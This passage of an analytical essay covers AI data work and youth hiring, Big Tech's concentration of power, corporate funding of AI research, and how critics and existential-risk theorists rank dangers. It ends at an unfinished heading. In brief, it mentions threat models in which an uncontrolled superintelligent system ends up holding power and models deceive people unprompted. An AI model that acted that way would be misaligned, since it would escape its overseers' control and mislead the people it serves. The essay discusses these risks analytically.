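AI companies need workers to train their models. This data work includes drawing boxes around pedestrians in photographs, removing violent text from training material and choosing the better of two chatbot answers. AI companies rarely employ these workers directly and instead pay a contractor, which may hire them through a second contractor. The workers often sign agreements not to discuss the job.

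Public attention to this labour grew in January 2023, when Time reported on Kenyans who had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could build a filter. The contractor Sama paid them take-home wages of $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Sama said the higher rate also covered its other costs. In 2025 the labour-rights group Equidem published interviews with 113 data workers and content moderators, mostly in Africa and Latin America, and recorded more than 60 cases of serious psychological harm. Such interviews can show that the harm occurs but not how common it is.

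Data work is no longer confined to poor countries. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 American data workers by a union and its allies, found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. In September 2025 Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, paid some raters $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other firms got $18 to $22 for the same work. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train models, has said its average pay is more than $85 an hour.

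Some AI has plainly depended on poverty wages, though not all of it does. Both the low-paid and the better-paid jobs are insecure. GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 raters in 2025, and Wired saw documents indicating that it was using raters to train a system that could rate answers automatically. Braverman's pattern is easier to see here than in most offices, because the raters were recording their own judgement to train a system that might replace them.

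### Fewer openings for young workers

Large-scale replacement of workers would show up first in employment records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for it in American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the other jobs rather than losses in the exposed ones.

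Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks better. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the figures don't establish that AI caused the decline. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data.

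French researchers reached a similar result with different measures. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively had about as many employees as one would expect from other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

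CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported in November that a Statistics Canada study had found little evidence that AI caused the drop in youth hiring in Canada. Head Topics also reported that hiring of young people had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This points to a weak economy, which CSLS's *The Weakest Link* also cites as part of the explanation for Canadian youth unemployment.

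The three countries' results conflict less than the headlines suggest. The American gap compares jobs exposed to AI with unexposed ones, so it would exist even if a slump had cut hiring everywhere. A slump can cause most of the fall in hiring while AI adds to it. AI has probably reduced openings for young people in some office jobs, but nobody has yet measured the reduction well. This effect is much smaller than the full replacement of human labour that some existential-risk researchers fear.

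### Does the threat alone discipline workers?

The sociologist Alex Hanna is director of research at DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, and wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with the linguist Emily Bender. In an interview with Hayes (2026), *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, Hanna argues that AI "is leveraged as a cudgel against the working class". On this view, employers only need workers to believe that a machine will soon be able to do their jobs. Workers who believe this will accept lower pay or take worse jobs correcting the software's output.

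The idea that employers can use the threat of automation against workers is older than AI. Babbage told workers that strikes were self-defeating because they drove employers to invent machines that could replace the strikers. Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, have built a model of the American economy in which just having the option to automate a job weakens the worker's position in wage talks. The mechanism makes economic sense in their model, but only evidence from workplaces could show that employers are now using AI this way.

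DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) cites a survey in which 62% of French people said AI puts jobs at risk. If that fear were holding down wages, pay in occupations exposed to AI should have fallen behind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the labor market had so far adjusted through employment and not base pay, which is evidence against a simple link between fear and lower wages. But base pay excludes bonuses, and payroll records can't show whether people work faster or complain less.

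A more promising explanation is that workers find it harder to leave. A worker can resist a bad manager much more easily if another employer would hire her. The Bank of Canada finds that since 2019 unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while people in those occupations have lost or left their jobs about as often as anyone else. In France, contracts may be ending less often because people are afraid to quit, or only because employers are keeping staff they value. Research that separated resignations from dismissals could distinguish these explanations. Even so, a worker who stays because hiring is slow is under pressure, and her employer benefits, whether AI or a weak economy caused the slowdown.

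Fear can also make workers organise. In a 2022 survey study, Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh found that people who were more afraid of automation were more likely to say they would join a union. Two disputes in 2023 had opposite outcomes. Helpline staff at the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, voted to unionise and learned within days that the charity would close the helpline. The helpline had only a handful of paid staff, and closing it would not reduce the charity's revenue. The charity promoted a chatbot instead, denied that it was a replacement, and withdrew it after it gave users dieting advice. The Writers Guild, which could halt Hollywood production, struck for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from requiring screenwriters to use AI.

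## Why critics say AI concentrates power in a few companies

Most employers, police forces and welfare offices buy or rent the AI they use, and only a handful of suppliers offer the most capable models. Critics therefore say that AI gives suppliers power over these organisations, as well as giving the organisations more power over their workers or claimants.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, has made this argument for years. In *Artificial Power*, the institute's survey of the industry, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) write that AI "is fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech", meaning companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They want to ask whether it is good for society that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has so much power and answers to so few people, and they think it is a mistake to ask instead whether ChatGPT is useful.

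### How money turns into influence

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the data centres that hold them cost billions of dollars. A company that can't afford its own computing power, or "compute", has to rent it, mainly from the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. More compute has generally meant better models. A company that already owns a search engine or office software can put its model in front of hundreds of millions of people at once. Those users bring revenue and data, which help to pay for and improve the next model. Eventually schools, hospitals and ministries depend on the product, which gives politicians a reason to keep its owner happy.

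An incumbent can profit from a challenger at several of these steps. Under the agreement that Brennan and colleagues describe, Microsoft took 20% of OpenAI's revenue in mid-2025, or $4 of each $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI also spent more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's services. Anthropic had similar ties to Amazon and Google, which invested in it and rented it computers.

A rival could in principle enter at any stage. Raising the money is hard but possible. CoreWeave, a newer company that rents out AI chips, did it with Nvidia's backing. But Brennan and colleagues found it deep in debt and almost entirely dependent on business from companies like Microsoft, with which it was trying to compete. Governments can also provide the money. The European Commission has announced a €20 billion programme for "gigafactories" with 100,000 chips each, but it will probably have to buy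 the chips from Nvidia.

A rival could also find a way to train good models with less compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's latest model. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for R1's base model at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Brennan and colleagues explain the difference by noting that cheap models benefit companies that already have customers. They also expect cheaper AI to increase the total demand for compute, much as more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal in the nineteenth century. For example, if the price of an answer falls by 90% and people ask for 20 times as many answers, total spending doubles.

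It is somewhat suspicious to argue that the big cloud companies win whether compute is scarce or cheap. But the argument implies that their market share will hold up in both cases, which can be checked against the figures.

Reaching users has turned out to be easier for a newcomer than it looks. OpenAI had no search engine, phone or office software when it launched ChatGPT, and it still attracted hundreds of millions of people. Brennan and colleagues note that OpenAI later offered to buy Google's Chrome browser if a court forced Google to sell it, and conclude that AI startups can't grow without Big Tech's infrastructure. But OpenAI may have wanted Chrome without needing it. In September 2025 the judge let Google keep Chrome, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with Google's search engine.

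The step from users to data is probably the weakest. Language models learn mostly from text that several companies can collect or license, whereas a search engine improves with clicks that its rivals never see. Many business contracts also forbid the supplier from training on the customer's data. A programmer can often switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of code.

### Spending, shares and profits

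Five American companies planned as much as $828 billion in combined capital spending for 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year. The $828 billion includes spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates of the companies' shares of the world's cloud market.

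| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Cloud share, third quarter of 2025 | Cloud share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 29% | 26% |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion | 13% | 16% |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 20% | 19% |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | – | – |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | up to $88 billion | outside the top ten | 3% |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 62% of the market in 2025 and 61% a year later. Over that year the market grew by 55%, to $168 billion a quarter. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten and the leaders changed places, but the three biggest companies' combined share barely fell, as Brennan and colleagues would have predicted.

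The cloud market is not highly concentrated by a measure economists often use, which squares each company's percentage share and adds up the results. The market scores about 1,350, while a pure monopoly would score 10,000. In their 2023 merger guidelines, American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. But the score treats all the companies as independent rivals, and Anthropic is partly funded by Amazon and Google.

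Nvidia's high profit margins suggest that buyers of AI chips have few good alternatives. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, and net income of $65.3 billion. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so for every $100 of sales it spent only about $25 on making and supplying the product. Such margins also give customers a strong reason to create alternatives, and Google and Amazon already design their own AI chips.

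The companies that buy the chips are less comfortable. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, four of the five in the table, all except Microsoft, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. They seem to be spending this much because each is afraid of the others, whereas a settled monopolist doesn't usually spend this way. But very few companies could survive spending at this rate, which keeps others out.

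Brennan and colleagues argue that Big Tech will come out ahead even if the AI boom fails, because it can use the data centres for ordinary computing, cancel leases and leave electricity companies with the cost of unneeded power lines. They concede that the newest AI facilities are harder to convert. Their claim that Big Tech will come out ahead now looks overstated, since shareholders carry a lot of the risk. On 30 October 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about AI spending.

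Their claim that no profitable uses of AI were "even on the horizon" has held up less well. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Some of that money comes from AI startups spending their investors' money, and Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the new cloud companies to struggle to make a profit. Even so, it is no longer plausible that customers are getting nothing useful for their money.

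### Cheap models and open models

The price of using AI has fallen very quickly. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, a model about as good as the one behind the first version of ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and seven cents by October 2024. Tokens are the word fragments in which companies measure usage. However, the seven-cent model came from Google. Customers gained a great deal, but the lower price did not take business away from the largest companies.

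Open-weight models look like a bigger problem for the critics' argument. A company that releases one publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The best of these now come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest American models. An organisation that can accept that delay therefore doesn't need an American supplier.

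In a 2024 *Nature* article, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West anticipated the objection that open models spread power. They accept that these models let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend other people's work, but deny that this is enough to spread power, because developers need more than a model. Meta, for instance, released its Llama models without the training data, and its licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Many developers build models with free software that Meta or Google created, so their work fits easily into those companies' products. Developers also still need someone to supply the compute.

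R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte chips can hold together, so most organisations that want to run the full model will rent a machine. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud catalogue within ten days of the release, which allowed it to earn money from a model that was expected to threaten it.

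Widder, Whittaker and West are right about what it takes to train a new model, but they understate how much a downloaded copy changes. The American order that cut Indian developers off from two of Anthropic's models could not have disabled a model already on their own machines. Someone with a copy can also move it from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's, or to a local provider, and nobody can raise its price or quietly alter how it behaves. The user still depends on whoever owns the hardware, but can choose among several such companies.

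The user also depends on the publisher for the next version. A copy from last spring still works, but it falls further behind every month, and no one has promised to keep releasing better ones for free.

### The comparison with empire

Karen Hao, an American journalist who has reported on OpenAI since 2019, argues in *Empire of AI* (2025) that the leading AI companies resemble colonial empires. In her account, they take resources that aren't theirs, such as the work of writers and artists, and pay poor people badly to refine them. They hire so many of the experts that they come to control what the public knows about AI. They also present themselves as the good empire that has to become strong before an evil one does. She follows the supply chain to the Kenyans who labelled violent text for OpenAI and to Chileans who fought a Google data centre.

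Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias had already developed the idea of "data colonialism" in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They think companies now treat the details of people's lives as colonisers treated land, as if they were there for the taking. They compare the terms of service that nobody reads with the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who couldn't understand it. In their view, data colonialism shares the function of historical colonialism, which was to take things on a huge scale and build a new economic order on them, but they say explicitly that it doesn't repeat the violence.

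The comparison with colonialism covers things that market shares leave out, namely where the work and the profits end up, and how companies generally took data first and discussed permission later. It also explains why fierce competition among AI companies doesn't reassure critics, since fierce competition between Britain and France did little to help the people they colonised.

But data are not much like land. A farmer who loses a field can't grow anything on it, whereas a novelist whose book goes into a training set still has the book. She is harmed if the model's output then competes with her work, but that harm differs from losing land and calls for a different remedy. Most users also get something they want in return for their data, and they can stop using a product, although this is harder when an employer or a school has chosen it.

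Unlike empires, which ruled with their own armies and courts, AI companies are subject to courts they don't control, and they sometimes lose. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, because it had downloaded pirated copies. But the judge had also found that a company could lawfully train on books without the authors' permission, so the authors were compensated for the piracy but got no say over the training. In Chile, an environmental court partly reversed the permit for Google's data centre in 2024, and Google said it would start again with a different design.

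Hao's account of that data centre contained a serious mistake. The book originally said the centre could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the district's entire population. Hao corrected the figure, which involved a confusion of units, after the blogger Andy Masley questioned it in 2025. The correction undermines the image of a company using up a town's water, but the residents' objections didn't depend on that figure.

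### Selling to people and deciding for them

A company can have a large market share but little political power, or the reverse. Political power is the ability to settle questions in which other people have a stake, such as who pays for a new power line. Nvidia probably has the strongest market position in the industry, yet the Biden administration restricted its sales to China over its objections. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let it sell China a better chip, on condition that the government got 25% of the proceeds.

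Companies that compete for customers can also win political fights together. Brennan and colleagues give an example from Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the world. State lawmakers introduced bills on oversight, transparency and who should pay to supply the centres. The industry opposed them, and a political committee linked to its lobby group gave lawmakers more than $100,000. All but one of the bills failed. The governor vetoed the remaining bill, which would only have allowed assessments of the centres' effects on water and farmland. The money's influence is hard to judge, because Virginia also earns a lot of tax from data centres. Still, more competition between Amazon and Google would not have helped the bills' supporters.

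Indiana shows how companies can benefit from competition among governments. The state exempts data centres from its 7% sales tax on electricity for up to 50 years. A large centre might spend $492.6 million a year on power, so the exemption would save its owner about $34.5 million a year, or $1.7 billion over 50 years. At least 32 states offer something similar, so without the exemption the centre might have gone elsewhere and paid Indiana nothing. But this also means that the states are mostly bidding against each other for buildings that companies would have built anyway.

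Some of AI Now's evidence on electricity is weaker. Brennan and colleagues blame data centres for six price increases that raised household bills in Georgia by 37% in under two years. But Georgians were also paying for two new nuclear reactors that had opened years late and billions of dollars over budget.

Companies also gain influence from their size, even when they are losing money. When *Artificial Power* came out, seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. "If these tech companies sneeze, the rest of the market would catch pneumonia," the economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez. A government worried about voters' pensions will hesitate before doing anything that might bring those shares down. Negative cash flow is decent evidence against the claim that these companies are collecting easy monopoly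 profits, but it isn't evidence that they lack political power. They might even gain power by borrowing so much that their failure would hurt everyone else.

So far the companies seem to have done best against state and county governments and electricity regulators. They have done much worse against national-security officials, as Anthropic found when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Critics who describe the companies as new sovereigns have to explain this difference.

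### Who pays for AI research

Companies may also influence what everyone else knows about AI, as Whittaker argued in her 2021 essay "The Steep Cost of Capture". In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current boom. Whittaker attributes the win less to new ideas than to old methods running on much more data and computing power. Technology companies had the most of both, so the field moved towards problems that suited them. Academics who wanted to do leading work had to borrow a company's resources or take a second job there, and either way they had a reason not to annoy it. She compares this to the Cold War, when the American military paid for much of the country's science and influenced which questions scientists asked.

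The 2012 contest only partly fits her story, because the corporate advantage mostly came afterwards. The winners were three researchers at the University of Toronto, who trained their network on two video-game graphics cards, using pictures that other academics had assembled. Google bought the winners' company a few months later.

Industry's role in AI research then grew fast. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured this growth in a 2023 *Science* paper. About 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. The share of papers at leading conferences with an author from industry rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The last figure matters most for Whittaker's argument, because academics can't study a model closely unless its owner lets them.

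For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues took the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by hand according to what each presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of the papers and efficiency in 84%. None mentioned justice or autonomy, and only two mentioned possible harms. The share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. Including funding, 79% of the later papers had some tie to a company.

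The figures on corporate ties are fairly solid. Birhane and colleagues' further claim, that these values tend to centralise power, depends much more on interpretation. Researchers describing a faster way to train a network have no obvious reason to mention justice. Efficiency could also help small laboratories catch up, as it helped DeepSeek. Birhane and colleagues reply that the papers usually treat efficiency as a way to build bigger systems, not to use fewer resources. The annotators agreed only moderately about which values a given paper expressed, though they agreed well about which were most common overall. In 2020, just after the sample ends, NeurIPS, one of the conferences studied, began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their work.

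*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025), a larger and more recent analysis, reached a similar conclusion about funding. It examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers grew in number and in influence, measured by citations. They were also more insular than papers without such funding and more likely to cite recent work. Funding may not explain the citations, because companies presumably prefer to fund researchers whose work is already influential.

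None of this shows that company money changes researchers' conclusions. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) approaches that question through the history of the tobacco industry. In 1954 tobacco companies took out advertisements in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with those who protected public health, and they set up a body to fund independent research. Lawyers often chose the projects, rejecting proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous and funding work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The public learned of this decades later from documents released through lawsuits.

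Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for financial ties to large technology companies. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from such a company at some point. Among those who had written about the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had. When past jobs and funding for graduate study are also counted, 32 of those 33 had ties.

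These numbers exclude another 118 professors whose funding was unknown, and a single award from many years ago counts the same as a laboratory's entire budget. In Abdalla and Abdalla's tables, 48 of all 83 professors who worked on AI had received such money, which is also 58%. So at least at these four universities, the companies were funding AI research in general rather than singling out ethicists.

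Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can influence people without anyone planning it, because a professor who needs grants will drift towards questions that funders find interesting. They don't claim that the companies intend to distort research, and they admit that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect, not least because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. They chose it partly for the disgust it provokes. Critics also worry that philanthropists' money influences research on AI safety in the same way.

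The evidence that the tobacco industry influenced research is much stronger than the evidence about AI companies. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on passive smoking and found that 37% concluded it was not harmful. Three-quarters of those had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. A similar study of AI could compare what researchers with and without company funding conclude about, for example, the accuracy of facial recognition. Without such a comparison, the best evidence of interference concerns the companies' own staff. Leaked documents showed that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on sensitive topics. Timnit Gebru lost her job there in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, though Google maintained that she had resigned.

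Outsiders will also learn less from counting papers as companies publish less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, its training data and the amount of compute out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Even a professor with no corporate funding couldn't have checked how OpenAI built the model.

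## Why critics and existential-risk theorists rank dangers differently

OpenAI gave safety as one of its reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4. Existential-risk theorists and critics of concentrated power can agree on what OpenAI did and still disagree about which harm is worse. For the critics, a company that outsiders can't check is a large part of the danger. Some of the theorists would rather no laboratory published such details, because a rival could use them to build a stronger model sooner.

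### Five points of difference

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare MIRI's and DAIR's views on what the future looks like, who wins and loses, what science is for, and how much people can still change. Five narrower questions matter most for ranking dangers. The table below gives typical answers, though many people on each side would change one or two.

| | Critics of concentrated power | Existential-risk theorists |
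|---|---|---|
| What is the dangerous agent? | The companies, agencies and employers that use AI | An AI system that its makers can't control |
| Who is harmed? | Mostly people with little power, such as claimants, migrants and low-paid workers | Everyone, including the system's owners |
| When? | Now, and for years already | Perhaps within a decade, and then permanently |
| What counts as evidence? | Documented cases, audits, court records and testimony | Experiments, forecasts and arguments about how trained systems will behave |
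| How do future people count? | Rarely as a separate group, since people already harmed come first | As possible victims who could vastly outnumber everyone alive |

MIRI's answer to the first question has two stages. Oldenburg and Papyshev point out that in MIRI's account, the governments, armies or laboratories that control a superintelligent system gain great power at first, but the system itself ends up holding it. In DAIR's account, technology keeps serving people who are already powerful unless communities organise against it. The two organisations could therefore agree about the next few years and still prepare for different disasters. Each also treats its own disaster as nearly inevitable unless people adopt its remedy, so it has little reason to weigh that disaster against others, which makes compromise harder.

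Critics and existential-risk theorists also disagree about evidence. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, divides AI's risks into "observable" ones, such as job losses, bias and concentrated power, and "speculative" ones, such as a superintelligent system with the wrong goals. He wants governments to focus on the observable risks. He states the critics' standard clearly but applies it unevenly, because his observable harms include a forecast of more than 300 million jobs "at risk".

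Critics and existential-risk theorists have a real philosophical disagreement about future people. Liberal Currents' *Elon Musk's Artificial God* quotes Nick Bostrom calling disasters that leave survivors "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". The reasoning goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Critics object that this ranks the actual dead of a nuclear war below people who may never exist. Philosophers have not settled whether merely possible people can have claims on the living, but extinction can rank very high as a danger even if they have none.

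### Expected deaths

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball recounts that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over the danger. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

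Expected deaths are the number of people an event would kill multiplied by the chance that it happens. If AI has a 10% chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive, that makes 800 million expected deaths, which is more than 650 years of road deaths at the World Health Organization's estimate of about 1.2 million a year. Hardly anything else a government does about AI could matter as much as preventing this. If the chance is one in a million, expected deaths fall to 8,000, or about two and a half days of road deaths, and extinction would rank below many ordinary problems.

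The ranking also depends on whether anyone can change the risk. Suppose a government can pay for either a safety programme or a hospital software reform that is certain to save 1,000 lives. To match the reform, the programme has to lower the chance of extinction by one in 8 million. That means removing about a millionth of the risk if the chance starts at 10%, but an eighth of it if the chance starts at one in a million.

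Nobody could measure a change of one millionth in a risk, or even be sure of its direction. Richard Seymour notes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that fears of an AI catastrophe were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 to compete with DeepMind, which Google had bought. If that competition made companies build dangerous systems sooner, people who wanted to reduce the risk increased it. Raising the chance of human extinction from 10% to 10.1% would add 8 million expected deaths.

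Counting only deaths also leaves out most of the harms critics complain about. Robodebt produced false debts against more than half a million people, and a death count would miss the harm to most of them. Including such harms could easily change the ranking if the expected deaths from extinction are 8,000, but would be unlikely to if they are 800 million.

### Where the probabilities come from

Some estimates are far higher than Hubinger's. The magazine Arc reports that MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and that MIRI president Nate Soares puts them above 95%.

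None of these numbers comes from counting past cases, because no civilisation is known to have built superintelligent machines. Amsterdam, by contrast, could measure how often Smart Check was wrong because the program had processed nearly 1,600 applications. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, posted on the effective altruism movement's own forum, argues that a large number of worried experts is a poor substitute for evidence, since they may all share the same biases. Ball disputes the framing rather than the numbers. He complains that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best. The complaint is reasonable, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on how governments and armies would respond to a dangerous one.

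Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* lists more than 200 occasions on which a prominent person announced that the end of the world was approaching. This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but it is a poor basis for estimating the probability of one coming true. A textbook rule for estimating the chance of a first success after 200 failures gives about 0.5%, which is still 40 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. The rule also assumes that the predictions resemble each other, and most of these were religious. Moreover, the list could never have included a correct prediction, because nobody would have survived to add it.

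Existential-risk theorists reply that an unprecedented event has no frequency, and that governments planned for nuclear war without one. A common substitute is to divide the event into steps and estimate the chance of each. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, such as developers building a far more capable system, giving it the wrong goal and failing to notice. If each step has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of extinction is about 8%, but at 10% per step it falls to one in 100,000. Informed people disagree by that much about several of the steps, so the method can't produce a reliable total. It does identify steps that researchers can test, including whether models deceive people without being told to.

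Critics who reject a 10% estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe because no observed frequencies support it can't use the same reason to put the chance near zero.

### Unlimited stakes and known victims

Critics also suspect that the calculation would justify anything. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that at least 10 quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future. By that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Almost any project that claims to lower that risk could then outrank feeding people who are hungry today. Philosophers call the general problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which an unarmed thief promises his victim an enormous reward for handing over a wallet.

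This is a serious objection to arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous population. Someone who believes the chance of extinction is 10% doesn't need those arguments, because the risk to people alive today is enough to rank extinction first. But an existential-risk theorist who lowers that estimate to one in a million has to count future people to keep it there.

The critics argue on moral grounds that people who are already suffering should come first. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe to see the havoc AI causes. Expected-value calculations also leave out who harmed whom. When a state wrongly takes money from a claimant, it owes the money back, even if more expected value is at stake elsewhere. I think this is right about compensation, which shouldn't have to compete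 with safety research for money.

Putting known victims first is less convincing as a rule for using researchers' and regulators' time. There will always be known victims of something, so a government that always followed this rule would never prepare for anything new. If existential-risk theorists are right that people would get no second attempt, preparation has to come before the event. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* advised policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks but to understand the existential threat before AI becomes generally intelligent. How long that advice remains good depends on how quickly AI improves.

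### Do language models work?

Many critics rank extinction low because they think the technology is much less capable than its makers claim. In *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text. Bender had given the philosophical argument in a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller, in which they imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders. It learns which replies usually follow which messages, and can pass for one of the islanders in small talk. But when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with things. Bender and Koller argued that a language model trained only on text would be in the same position.

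McQuillan shares this low opinion. In a February 2023 post, he called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator" that guesses words well enough for readers to find sense in them. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes the writer Tyler Austin Harper, who argued that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all".

Mathematics is a hard test of this view, because a proof that merely sounds right is worthless. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). Lean checks every step mechanically, so a proof can't pass just because it sounds convincing.

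Models have also become good at long practical tasks. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated about 535,000 lines of a program into another programming language in 11 days. Paul Taylor wrote in the *London Review of Books* that in programming "the technology works, and the jobs are disappearing".

Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment probably fails as a guide to current systems. Text turned out to hold more usable information about the world than the experiment allows, and developers no longer train models only to imitate text. They also reward models for programs that run and answers that pass a test, which is feedback the octopus never had. Someone can still deny that a model understands a proof it writes, but that doesn't change what the model can do to a computer network or a labour market.

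The sceptics' complaint is more convincing where nothing checks the output. Proof-checking software rejects a false step, but a medical summary has no equivalent check, so a false sentence may reach the patient's file. McQuillan's description of text that readers mistake for knowledge still fits that case.

El Louadi's statistical argument for a slowdown was weak even in 2025. He compared annual research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with yearly gains on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best models were already scoring near 90%, so the gains had to shrink. He also looked for signs of AI speeding up its own development and reported "none observed". That finding is now out of date. The evaluator METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*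 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. People still supervise that research, so this is well short of Good's intelligence explosion.

Some people on the left have drawn the same conclusion. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, argues that scepticism about AI has warped the left's analysis, and that current methods are on track to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do intellectual work of almost any kind. He expects this to open a new phase of class struggle. He also thinks there is an AI investment bubble, which is compatible with his forecast because investors can overpay for a technology that works.

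### Seymour's thermostat

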